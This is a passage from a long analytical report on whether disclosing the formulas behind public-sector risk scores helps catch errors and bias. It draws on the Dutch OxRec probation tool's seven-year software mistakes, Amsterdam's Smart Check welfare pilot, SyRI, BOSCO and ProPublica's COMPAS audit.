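Making an estimate before seeing the tool's may also help people notice unusual cases. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to price every apartment before introducing the model, participants who later saw its weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. But people may cling to their first opinion. Even the best group in Green and Chen's study would have predicted more accurately by copying the tool.

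Based on their results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also propose hiding the weights until the official asks for them, but they did not test this. It would at least let an official who suspects a mistake check the formula, without crowding the screen in every case.

### Volunteers, professionals and officials

Most of these participants were volunteers who read a short description and had nothing at stake beyond a small bonus. A judge has training and experience, may hear from lawyers, and has to answer for the decision. Some research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that accountability reduces automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

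People with more experience do not necessarily judge better when to rely on a tool. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on medical diagnosis, more experienced pathologists relied less on a machine's advice, which protects them from its mistakes but may also lead them to ignore good advice. Time pressure seemed to increase the machine's influence, so an overworked caseworker may be more easily swayed by a tool than a volunteer who is not rushed.

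Training may not change the pattern much either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct machine advice more often than they accepted incorrect machine advice.

The closest evidence on courts comes from Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, who surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law in late 2022. Respondents estimated the chance that defendants from Broward County would commit another felony. They then saw advice and could revise their answer. The researchers attributed the same advice at random to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the respondent. They measured its weight like this:

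weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A respondent who starts at 40 percent, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45 gives the advice a weight of 0.25.

The professionals gave the advice a weight below one half in 79 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent in an earlier experiment on a national sample. Both groups gave the algorithm's advice slightly more weight than the judge's, so on this point the national sample was a fair guide to professionals. But fewer than 30 of the respondents had been judges, and the results don't show whether respondents followed the advice in the right cases.

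The survey also gives a reason to distrust officials' own accounts of what they need from a tool. One respondent distrusted the algorithm because "I have no idea what it's calculating", but still gave its advice some weight. Another wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Some who said they trusted the algorithm gave its advice less weight than average. If officials say a published formula would make them more willing to use a score, an agency shouldn't assume that publishing one will change what they do.

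The objection about volunteers is strongest where officials have information that the tool lacks, as the child protection teams in Colorado did. Green and Chen's participants had almost no such information. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the designers had divided the task between people and machines in advance. In those three, the combination did better on average than either alone, though chance could explain the result.

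None of these experiments gave serving judges or caseworkers the same score while randomly varying whether they also saw its formula. An agency could run that trial cheaply. For example, a court could borrow the Dane County method and print the score in every case, but the points behind it only in even-numbered cases.

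## A published formula that the software got wrong for seven years: the Dutch probation tool

From 2018, Dutch probation officers used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, whose inputs, weights and formula anyone can read in a scientific journal. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) ("risky use of algorithms"), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found that the officers' software had never applied that formula correctly. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, the formula on the screen was always the one that had produced the prediction.

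Three probation organisations advise Dutch prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. An officer interviews the person, consults judicial records and works through a questionnaire on nine areas of life, such as housing, money and addiction. The officer then answers 13 multiple-choice questions for OxRec, software that estimates the chance of any new offence, and of a new violent offence, within one year and within two. For any new offence, a risk below 30 percent counts as low, 30 to 50 percent as medium and anything above that as high. For violence, the limits are 10 and 30 percent. The probation service required OxRec in every advisory case, and in 2023 and 2024 officers used it more than 43,500 times a year.

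### Swedish weights for Dutch suspects

Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons in the 2000s. Before adopting it, the Dutch probation service asked the researchers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

The tool also greatly overestimated the risk of reoffending in the Netherlands, so the developers lowered every prediction by the same factor. This made the average prediction match the Dutch average reoffending rate but left the ranking of offenders unchanged. The inspectorate says OxRec relies on old Swedish data. Seena Fazel, one of the developers, objects that the team adapted the model for Dutch use. Both have a point, because the developers used Dutch data to correct the overall level of predicted risk, but the weights still come from Swedish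 prisoners.

The Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs also differ from the Swedish ones. In the Swedish data, a person counted as having a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children. The weight for having a job may therefore not suit a parent who stays at home.

The original model had two further inputs, migration background and severe mental illness. The service dropped the first because scoring people by ethnicity would have been direct discrimination. Everyone now gets 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners had one. The Dutch data did not record severe mental illness, so the tool assumes that nobody has it. That may do little harm when researchers estimate the risk of a whole group, but a defendant with psychosis gets a lower score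 than the original model would give. Officers could easily miss this, because one of the 13 questions asks about mental health problems in general.

Fazel expects the omission to have little effect, because no more than 3 percent of people in comparable samples have such conditions. That is a reasonable answer about the average score, but it doesn't help a judge whose defendant has one of these conditions.

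A careful reader of the published validation study could have learned about the lower AUC and the changed definitions, but the mistakes in the software were not in any publication.

### What the software got wrong

In 2025 the inspectors examined the program code, its version history and its design documents. They found three mistakes that had been there since 2018. The software had swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people, so it underestimated the risk for detained people and overestimated it for non-detained people. It also counted people detained for less than six months as non-detained. The swap happened to cancel out this second mistake, because it gave these people the correct formula, the one for detained people. The third mistake was in predicting any new offence, where the software gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

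A short calculation shows what the wrong weight does to a score. OxRec is a Cox model, a type of regression that adds up weights much as logistic regression does but converts the total into a risk differently. Let r be the risk for someone without a drug problem, and w the weight for having one. In a standard Cox model, an otherwise identical person with a drug problem has this risk:

risk = 1 − (1 − r)^(e^w)

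Suppose r is 33 percent. With the correct weight, e^0.571 is about 1.77, and the risk is 1 − 0.67^1.77, or 50.8 percent. With the wrong weight, e^0.512 is about 1.67, and the risk is 48.7 percent. The officer sees "medium" instead of "high". (The example leaves out the Dutch adjustment, which would change the figures but not the direction of the error.)

In this formula the wrong weight lowers a risk by at most about two percentage points, so it matters mostly near the border between two categories. But some of the errors the inspectorate calculated were larger than 15 points, so the swapped formulas probably caused most of the damage. The errors were much smaller for violent offences, where the formulas for detained and non-detained people differ less.

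### How many scores were wrong

The inspectorate listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers had intended and once as the service did, with the software mistakes and the two missing inputs.

| | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8 percent | 94.2 percent |
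| Category too low | 14.4 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Category too high | 6.7 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Predicted risk too low | 75 percent | 58 percent |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The software therefore chose the wrong category for any new offence in about 21 percent of combinations, and for violence in about 6 percent. The inspectorate gave every combination the same weight, however rare, so these are not percentages of people. A married woman with a high income, a drug problem and two years in prison counted as much as an unmarried, unemployed young man.

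This may have distorted both the number and the direction of the errors. The question about time in detention has four answers, and three of them are six months or longer. If the simulation used all four equally, people detained for at least six months made up three-quarters of it. They are presumably a much smaller share of the service's real clients, many of whom are suspects awaiting trial. The swap made scores too low for people in long detention and too high for people who were not detained, so the simulation probably exaggerates how often the software underestimated the risk. Among real clients, it may even have overestimated the risk more often than it underestimated it. News reports that the tool mostly made offenders look safer than they were depend on this unweighted count.

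In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate gave a higher figure, writing that the service had misjudged the risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". It didn't explain the difference. It may have rounded up from 21 percent, or it may have counted every combination with at least one wrong category, for any offence or for violence. That share must lie between 21 and 27 percent, depending on how often the two errors occur together. Either way, "recommendations" is the wrong word, because the inspectors simulated scores and did not recalculate those of real people.

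Fazel thinks the inspectorate overstated the problem. In an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he described a simulation of 100,000 people in which the average difference in predicted risk was about 1 percent. The average could be that small even if many individual scores were badly wrong, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. In the inspectorate's simulation of any new offence, the errors would average out to an underestimate of only about two points. Fazel did not explain in the email how the 100,000 people were chosen or whether errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

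Nobody knows how well the software predicted reoffending. The AUC of 0.68 comes from a study the developers did before the service began using OxRec, so it applies to the published formula and not to the program that officers used for seven years.

### Why nobody noticed

Someone could have found the mistakes by inventing a defendant, working out the risk by hand from the published formula and comparing it with the software's result. Nearly every prediction was wrong, so a few invented defendants would probably have been enough. But the service did not have adequate software tests. No single person or committee was responsible for its predictive tools, and the staff who knew something about them were scattered across the three organisations. Fazel says the original developers were not involved in the software.

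A defence lawyer could have tried the same calculation, since the percentage appears in the advisory report that goes to the defendant, the prosecutor and the judge. The lawyer would have needed all 13 answers, including the neighbourhood score, and some skill with statistics. A lawyer who got a different number might still have assumed the mistake was their own.

Following up real cases would also have exposed the swap, because detained people would have reoffended more often than the software predicted and other people less often. The service commissioned one validation before it introduced OxRec and none in the following seven years. It neglected both testing and inspection, so the case does not favour one over the other.

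Probation officers had little chance of noticing the error. They saw the percentages and the category but not the weights, so they could not tell which answers had raised a score. In Allegheny County, screeners could spot a wrong score by comparing it with the family's records. A Dutch officer who checked the records would have found all 13 answers correct, because the error was in the formula. Showing officers the weights would not have helped much, because 0.512 looks as plausible as 0.571 to someone who isn't checking it against the article.

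The service's training gave officers little reason to doubt the tool. An internal podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin and that they should not dismiss OxRec. Research suggests that tools predict better on average than unaided judgement, but it does not suggest that trained officers using a structured questionnaire do no better than chance. An AUC of 0.68 is also closer to 0.5, the score for a coin toss, than to 1, a perfect score.

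The podcast also discussed what to do when OxRec rated someone as low risk but the officer thought the risk was medium. It suggested checking whether the percentage was one or two points away from medium and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. The wrong drug weight alone could produce an error of that size.

The order of the screens gave the score more influence. The service describes OxRec as a mirror that officers hold up to their own assessment, but the software showed them the score and then immediately asked for their final judgement. Green and Chen's volunteers predicted best when they gave their own estimate before seeing a score. Dutch officers could disagree with the score, but they had to give reasons.

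In 2023 and 2024 the officer's final judgement matched OxRec in 78 percent of cases. The inspectors interviewed five officers. Some said that the score counted as much as their own assessment, that it saved them some thinking and explaining, and that it could settle a doubtful case. Others said that they still had to justify their estimate in full and could depart from the tool. An earlier study by the VU, a university in Amsterdam, found that the score and the criminal record influenced officers' final judgements most. For violent reoffending, the score had the most influence.

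As with the Spanish tools, the rate of agreement alone does not prove automation bias. If the software's category was right in about 79 percent of cases, officers who caught every wrong category would still have agreed with it about that often. Nothing suggests that the officers caught every error, but a supervisor who looked only at the rate of agreement could not have ruled that out.

Officers use three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences: Static-99R, Stable-2007 and Acute-2007. Each answer earns a whole number of points, which officers can see. The inspectors found no mistakes in how the software calculated the points. This gives some support to Rudin's preference for short points sheets, which leave a programmer less to get wrong and a user can add up by hand. However, the software did not calculate the combined category that the manuals require when officers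 use more than one tool.

Although officers could see the points in these tools, their judgements matched the tools' ratings in 82 percent of cases, slightly more often than they matched OxRec's. But officers who handle sexual offences get about six months of special training, so they may have had better reasons to agree. The tools' simplicity had not led to better testing either. Researchers had validated only Static-99R in the Netherlands, using data from 1995 to 2002, and had not examined its calibration.

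### The warning in 2020

Publication did help one critic. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a professor, objected in a Dutch law journal to OxRec's neighbourhood score, which the software derives from a person's postcode. People with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, so the score could reintroduce ethnicity, which the service had deliberately removed from the tool.

The service replied that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The minister responsible, Sander Dekker, answered an MP's questions in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020). He argued that the score reflected people's social and economic position, not their ethnicity, and that research showed it made the tool more accurate.

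These replies are hard to reconcile. The service could have dropped the neighbourhood score with little loss of accuracy if it hardly changes the result. If the score makes the tool noticeably more accurate, testing OxRec with and without it could have shown this, but nobody did that test. A fact about someone's social position can also be a proxy for their ethnicity.

The MP had also asked how much insight the service had into the tool's source code. Dekker answered that the developers had worked transparently, that their articles were open to everyone and that the tool was clear to the officers who used it. By then the software had been using the wrong formulas for about two years. Dekker described the published research accurately, but he did not answer the question about the code, and pursuing that question might have led someone to the mistakes. Nobody had checked the program, and the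 published research helped to reassure parliament about it.

In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published standards for risk profiling that list neighbourhood scores and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use such facts only under strict conditions, including showing that they substantially improve the tool and that no reasonable alternative exists. The inspectorate found that the service had not met these conditions and that its current use of OxRec was therefore prohibited. In the five years after Van Dijck's article, the service had taken no steps to measure, prevent or reduce possible discrimination.

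Jessica Westerik, director of Reclassering Nederland, the largest Dutch probation organisation, defended the earlier response. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), she said the service had taken the warning "very seriously" but that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. However, evidence that neighbourhood and income are linked to reoffending would not meet the institute's standard, because the other 11 inputs may already account for most of that link.

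Repairing the tool could make this problem worse. The inspectorate wants the service to recalculate all the weights without the missing inputs, which is statistically sound. But the Swedish model's weights for neighbourhood and income were estimated with migration background included. If developers retrain the model without it, those two weights may change to compensate, making neighbourhood and income stronger proxies for migration background than before.

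### The pause and the unanswered questions

The inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025 and recommended in its final report that the service repair OxRec quickly or suspend it. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using the tool until 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published the report. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times in those seven months, including some after the correction. In March the state secretary in charge told parliament in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) that the service had needed time to make new working arrangements and that an earlier pause would not have been responsible.

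During the pause, officers still estimate the risk of reoffending, using the questionnaire and a check by a colleague. In its reply to the inspectorate, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry said it wants to bring OxRec back once the service has made all the improvements, because it believes responsible use makes advice more efficient and consistent. The service will first check the whole program and investigate whether the neighbourhood and income inputs discriminate. It will remove them only if it finds unjustified discrimination, the state secretary told another MP in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026).

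Four days after the pause began, the service's entry in the Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, listed the tool as "in development", with a new Dutch validation under way. In July, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues were still examining whether a statistical formula of this kind falls under the EU's AI Act, in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (2026). The government promised parliament a progress report for autumn 2026.

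The effect on sentences is still unknown. An internal ministry note, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions about pretrial detention and punishment. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OxRec score. All of them cited the prediction for any new offence, which had the larger errors. Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings, so the total must be higher. But a mention does not show that the score was wrong in that case, or that it changed the sentence.

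Westerik could not rule out that courts had released people too early or given them longer sentences because of the mistakes, though she thought it very unlikely. The state secretary told parliament there was no known case of anyone demonstrably receiving a harsher punishment. That is not very reassuring, because the inspectorate did not investigate how the scores had affected advice or sentences, and the ministry says nobody can now find out. Its reason is that every recommendation rested on a human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct.

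This is probably true of any single case, but not of thousands of cases together. If the service still has the answers officers entered, it can correct the formulas and the drug weight and see whose category changes. Researchers could then compare people the software put in the wrong category with similar people it put in the right one, and see whether officers' advice and judges' sentences differed between the two groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues used a computer fault in Allegheny County in much the same way.

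## What public disclosure has led to

Anyone could read OxRec's formula, but for seven years nobody compared it with the software that Dutch probation officers were using. Other disclosures have had more effect, though seldom the effect campaigners hoped for. The effect depended largely on what information people received and what they could do with it.

### Registers

The British government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. The standard is a template that public bodies fill in for each tool and publish in an online repository. Each record must cover how the tool contributes to decisions, how humans oversee it, its technical specifications and its risks, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

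At first, few public bodies took part. In March 2024 the repository held seven records, Computer Weekly reported, and only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied with the standard. The government had announced in February that it would make the standard mandatory for central departments. By May 2025 there were 59 records, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). In 2026 *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, put the number at 125, and Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* put it at 136, from 73 public bodies.

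Nobody knows what share of the government's tools the published records cover. In February 2026 the minister, Ian Murray, told an MP that no single mandatory system counts the AI tools in use, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The requirement to publish records is a policy, not a law. The government enforces it partly by making teams promise a record before they receive funds for a new tool, so a tool that a department already runs and pays for may never face this check.

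Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by that March. But the exercise left out the public bodies that departments sponsor, and relied on departments to recognise their own tools. A record can also omit most of what an auditor needs. For example, the one for the Universal Credit advances model leaves out the training data.

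Few members of the public would know to look for such a record, according to *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, which the government commissioned from BritainThinks. Participants expected journalists and researchers to read the records for them. To some extent that has happened. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wrote in *Everything, everywhere, all at once* that people were "only now" starting to get a picture of how the government uses these tools, and complained that there were just 47 records. But the government's accounts of the standard mention no tool that a department corrected because somebody had read its record.

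*The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) describes how the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched its own register in February 2023 with 41 tools, when the official repository covered six. By October the charity's register had 55. Agencies write the official records about themselves, whereas the charity's researchers flag tools that may discriminate and tools for which they know of no equality or data protection assessment, giving claimants' lawyers a starting point.

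Finding this information takes a lot of work. The charity asked about a tool that helps the Home Office choose which planned marriages to investigate as shams. According to Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness*, officials disclosed that the tool now used six criteria instead of eight, but did not make clear whether any of the original eight remained. A couple under investigation may receive only a letter, with no indication that software was involved.

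The charity Public Law Project proposes in *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* that agencies should have to tell people whenever a tool has helped to make a decision about them. British law requires less. Since February 2026 people have had a right to information about significant decisions based solely on automated processing, explains Huq (2026) in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. This right does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even when the software materially influenced the outcome. It therefore does not cover many uses of risk scores, because an official usually makes the final decision.

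The Dutch Algorithm Register has a different weakness, which is that a detailed entry can still mislead. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. It lists the data sources and the steps officials take after a flag, links to the data protection assessment, and marks the model as out of use. But the city still claims there that Smart Check judges applications better than its staff do and treats most groups more equally. Amsterdam abandoned the model because a pilot contradicted those claims, yet they remained when it last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years later. Anyone who relied on the register would therefore conclude that the city had given up a tool that worked.

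### Rotterdam's model and a lucky mistake

Outsiders need more than a description of a model to test it themselves. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, spent two years seeking the training data, model file and code for one welfare model.

According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), Rotterdam was the only city its reporters approached that handed over a model file, and only after a year of negotiations. The reporters got the training data by luck, because officials sent them histograms without realising that the source code contained it. With the model file and training data, the reporters could examine how the model scored women, parents and people with poor Dutch. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

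Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, two years before the reporters published this investigation. These dates contradict Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which credits the investigation with eventually forcing the city to suspend the model. The city's own audit office had criticised its use of algorithms in spring 2021, without relying on a records request. The journalists did give the public a detailed account of how the model worked, six years after the city began using it.

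### Smart Check

When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the code and documents of its Smart Check model in 2023, the city sent everything at once and invited the reporters to a meeting. Officials were proud of the model and thought they had learned from scandals elsewhere.

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each application for welfare and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design a model that would take over the caseworker's screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

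The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each input affects the score, as do the generalised additive models that Rudin recommends. It used 15 inputs, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

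The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", though caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective, so the model could pick up the investigators' biases.

The city tested the model for bias before using it. It first had to decide what bias meant, because the original model looked different depending on how one measured it. Lighthouse Reports published these figures:

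| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 34.6 percent | 53.0 percent |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7 percent | 17.7 percent |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9 percent | 43.9 percent |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.6 percent | 33.3 percent |

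Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but on the last one a flag was more often wrong for a Dutch applicant. This happened because about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had the label "investigation-worthy", compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ this way, a model that makes mistakes can't satisfy every definition of fairness, and improving one figure tends to worsen another. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations.

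In May 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications, and experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

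To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases in which a non-Western applicant had made significant errors counted for less, and similar cases with Western applicants counted for more. They did the reverse for applicants who had not needed investigating. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags, and accuracy improved by 20 percent in an internal test. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

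The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the developers early on to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The elected city council did not hear about the model until the month officials planned to begin the pilot, and had no vote on it.

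In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It was supposed to reduce investigations but mostly increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without, a bias the city had not checked for.

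The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold suited training data in which most people had the label, and was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The new bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, because 1,600 applications yield few wrong flags to compare. Suppose half of all applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 people, 44 women and 36 men. The gap would be 22 percent, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about four times in ten even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men.

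The pilot was weak evidence that the model discriminated against women, but it was too small to show that it didn't. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model that had shown such bias. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

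The people involved disagree about what went wrong. De Koning wanted about a year more to test and refine the model, which would at least have provided enough cases to measure the bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thinks no amount of testing would have helped, because the state should not judge people by predictions of this kind. He had also warned that equal error rates for migrants overall could hide unequal rates for migrant women. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council had distrusted the model from the start and wanted the city to deal with low benefits and burdensome paperwork instead.

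Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that by cancelling the model the city chose to keep a process it already knew to be biased. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought all the protocols had allowed officials to avoid asking what kinds of profiling the city considered justified.

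The pilot counts against a strong version of Rudin's case for readable models. Anyone could follow the effect of each input, but nobody predicted from the curves that the bias would reverse. The reversal became visible only when the city counted wrong flags among real applicants. Readability did help earlier, when the Participation Council objected to particular inputs. The city's own testing deserves more credit for the cancellation than the journalists do, because the journalists' full audit came later.

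That audit still showed that outsiders can test a welfare model without seeing anyone's file. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing the records of the people it had scored, so Lighthouse wrote tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only totals. This took a lot of time, and the reporters had to trust the city, which could in theory have invented the totals. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

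### What courts have forced agencies to reveal

Amsterdam cooperated voluntarily, but in other cases people had to sue. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government would not publish its indicators or risk model, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. A coalition of civil rights groups and a trade union took the state to court, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court found that the law had too few safeguards and that nobody outside the government, including the judges, could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. It did not find that the predictions were inaccurate. The government did not appeal.

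The Dutch state lost the SyRI case partly because it withheld the evidence it needed to defend the system. But the people SyRI had flagged did not learn from the ruling how the system had selected them.

In 2018, the Spanish transparency foundation Civio asked the government for the source code of BOSCO, software that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had found signs that BOSCO was refusing the discount to people entitled to it. The government refused to release the code, and lower courts sided with it, but in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the state to grant access. The court did not accept copyright or security as sufficient reasons to keep the code secret.

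BOSCO's code is especially useful to outsiders because the software applies legal rules rather than making predictions. A programmer can compare the code with the law and find cases where the software would wrongly refuse a pensioner. Reading a predictive tool's code can reveal programming mistakes like OxRec's, but it can't show whether the formula predicts well, because that depends on who later reoffends.

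In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A woman had been unable to get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The company might instead tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company considered the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

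This is a better right than access to a formula for someone who wants to correct an error or apply again, but it does little to reveal bias. A woman who learns that a higher income would have changed her result can't tell from that whether the tool makes more mistakes about women. Finding that out requires looking at many cases.

### An audit without the code

ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS showed how much outsiders can learn from a tool's results without seeing its formula. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores with criminal records to see who had committed a new crime within two years.

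COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. It had rated about 48 percent of white defendants who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants who did. These comparisons do not rely on the statistical model that Rudin criticised, which ProPublica used to try to show that the scores depended on race.

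The company that sold COMPAS replied that the scores meant much the same for Black and white defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk, roughly 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct, which was possible for the same mathematical reason as in Amsterdam. The dispute led researchers to prove that a tool can rarely satisfy both definitions of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates.

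ProPublica also published its data, so others could check its work. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample, which raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36 to 45 percent. The mistake affected the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend, but it hardly changed the false positive rates central to the story.

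The analysis influenced research but did not end the use of COMPAS. Two months after it appeared, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to keep using the tool but required warnings, including one that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk. A later experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača suggests that such a warning does little to change decisions.

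### Gaming, cost and undeserved trust

Agencies often object that disclosure helps people cheat. The objection is reasonable if a person can easily change an input without becoming less likely to do what the tool predicts, and the agency can't check that input. For example, a claimant who knows that a shared address raises their score might not mention a flatmate. But people can't change their age or erase a conviction to lower their PSA score, and most of Smart Check's inputs came from records the city already held.

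Even where gaming is a danger, it justifies less secrecy than agencies often want. An agency can withhold the exact threshold from applicants but give it to an auditor. It can also publish error rates by group, which show whether the tool works without revealing how to game it. In the SyRI case, the government did not give even the court enough information to check the system. The examples here do not show how much gaming results from disclosure, because Rotterdam had stopped using its model by the time the public learned its details, and Smart Check ended after a short pilot.

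Disclosure also takes staff time. The British government has had to offer sessions to help public bodies list their tools and write records, and Amsterdam's officials spent months running other people's tests. An agency can limit this work by giving more detail about tools that can seriously affect people than about others. It should not have to provide as much evidence about a program that blacks out names in documents as about one that picks people for investigation. The Dutch register already lists "impactful algorithms" such as Smart Check separately from other software.

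Publishing a tool can also give it undeserved credibility, which seems to be the more serious danger. Amsterdam's entry lists advantages that the pilot did not confirm. A register could reduce this problem by requiring agencies to give the date and result of the latest test on real cases, or to state that they have not done one.

### From disclosure to correction

Smart Check is the clearest case of evidence about a tool leading directly to its cancellation. The city counted the outcomes, its analysts could interpret them, and one official had the authority to stop the pilot. He also expected other politicians to criticise him if he continued it, so openness mattered even before any outsider had completed an audit.

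The other cases lacked at least one of these. ProPublica had outcome data and people who could analyse them, but no power over the courts that used COMPAS. Rotterdam had the power and the data but had not tested whether its model flagged some groups disproportionately. OxRec's formula was public, but nobody with the necessary skill had the job of checking the program. A register on its own provides none of the three, although journalists and lawyers can use it to find out which tools to ask about. Outcome data are not always essential. The judges in the SyRI case had the power to rule against the system, and they could end it because the government would not let anyone examine it.

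With no official disclosure, the public learned about the US Border Patrol's flagging of drivers from two Associated Press reporters in 2025, as Laperruque (2026) recounts in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*. Software scans the agency's records from automatic licence plate readers and marks vehicles as suspicious because of where and when they have travelled. Officers then stop the drivers.

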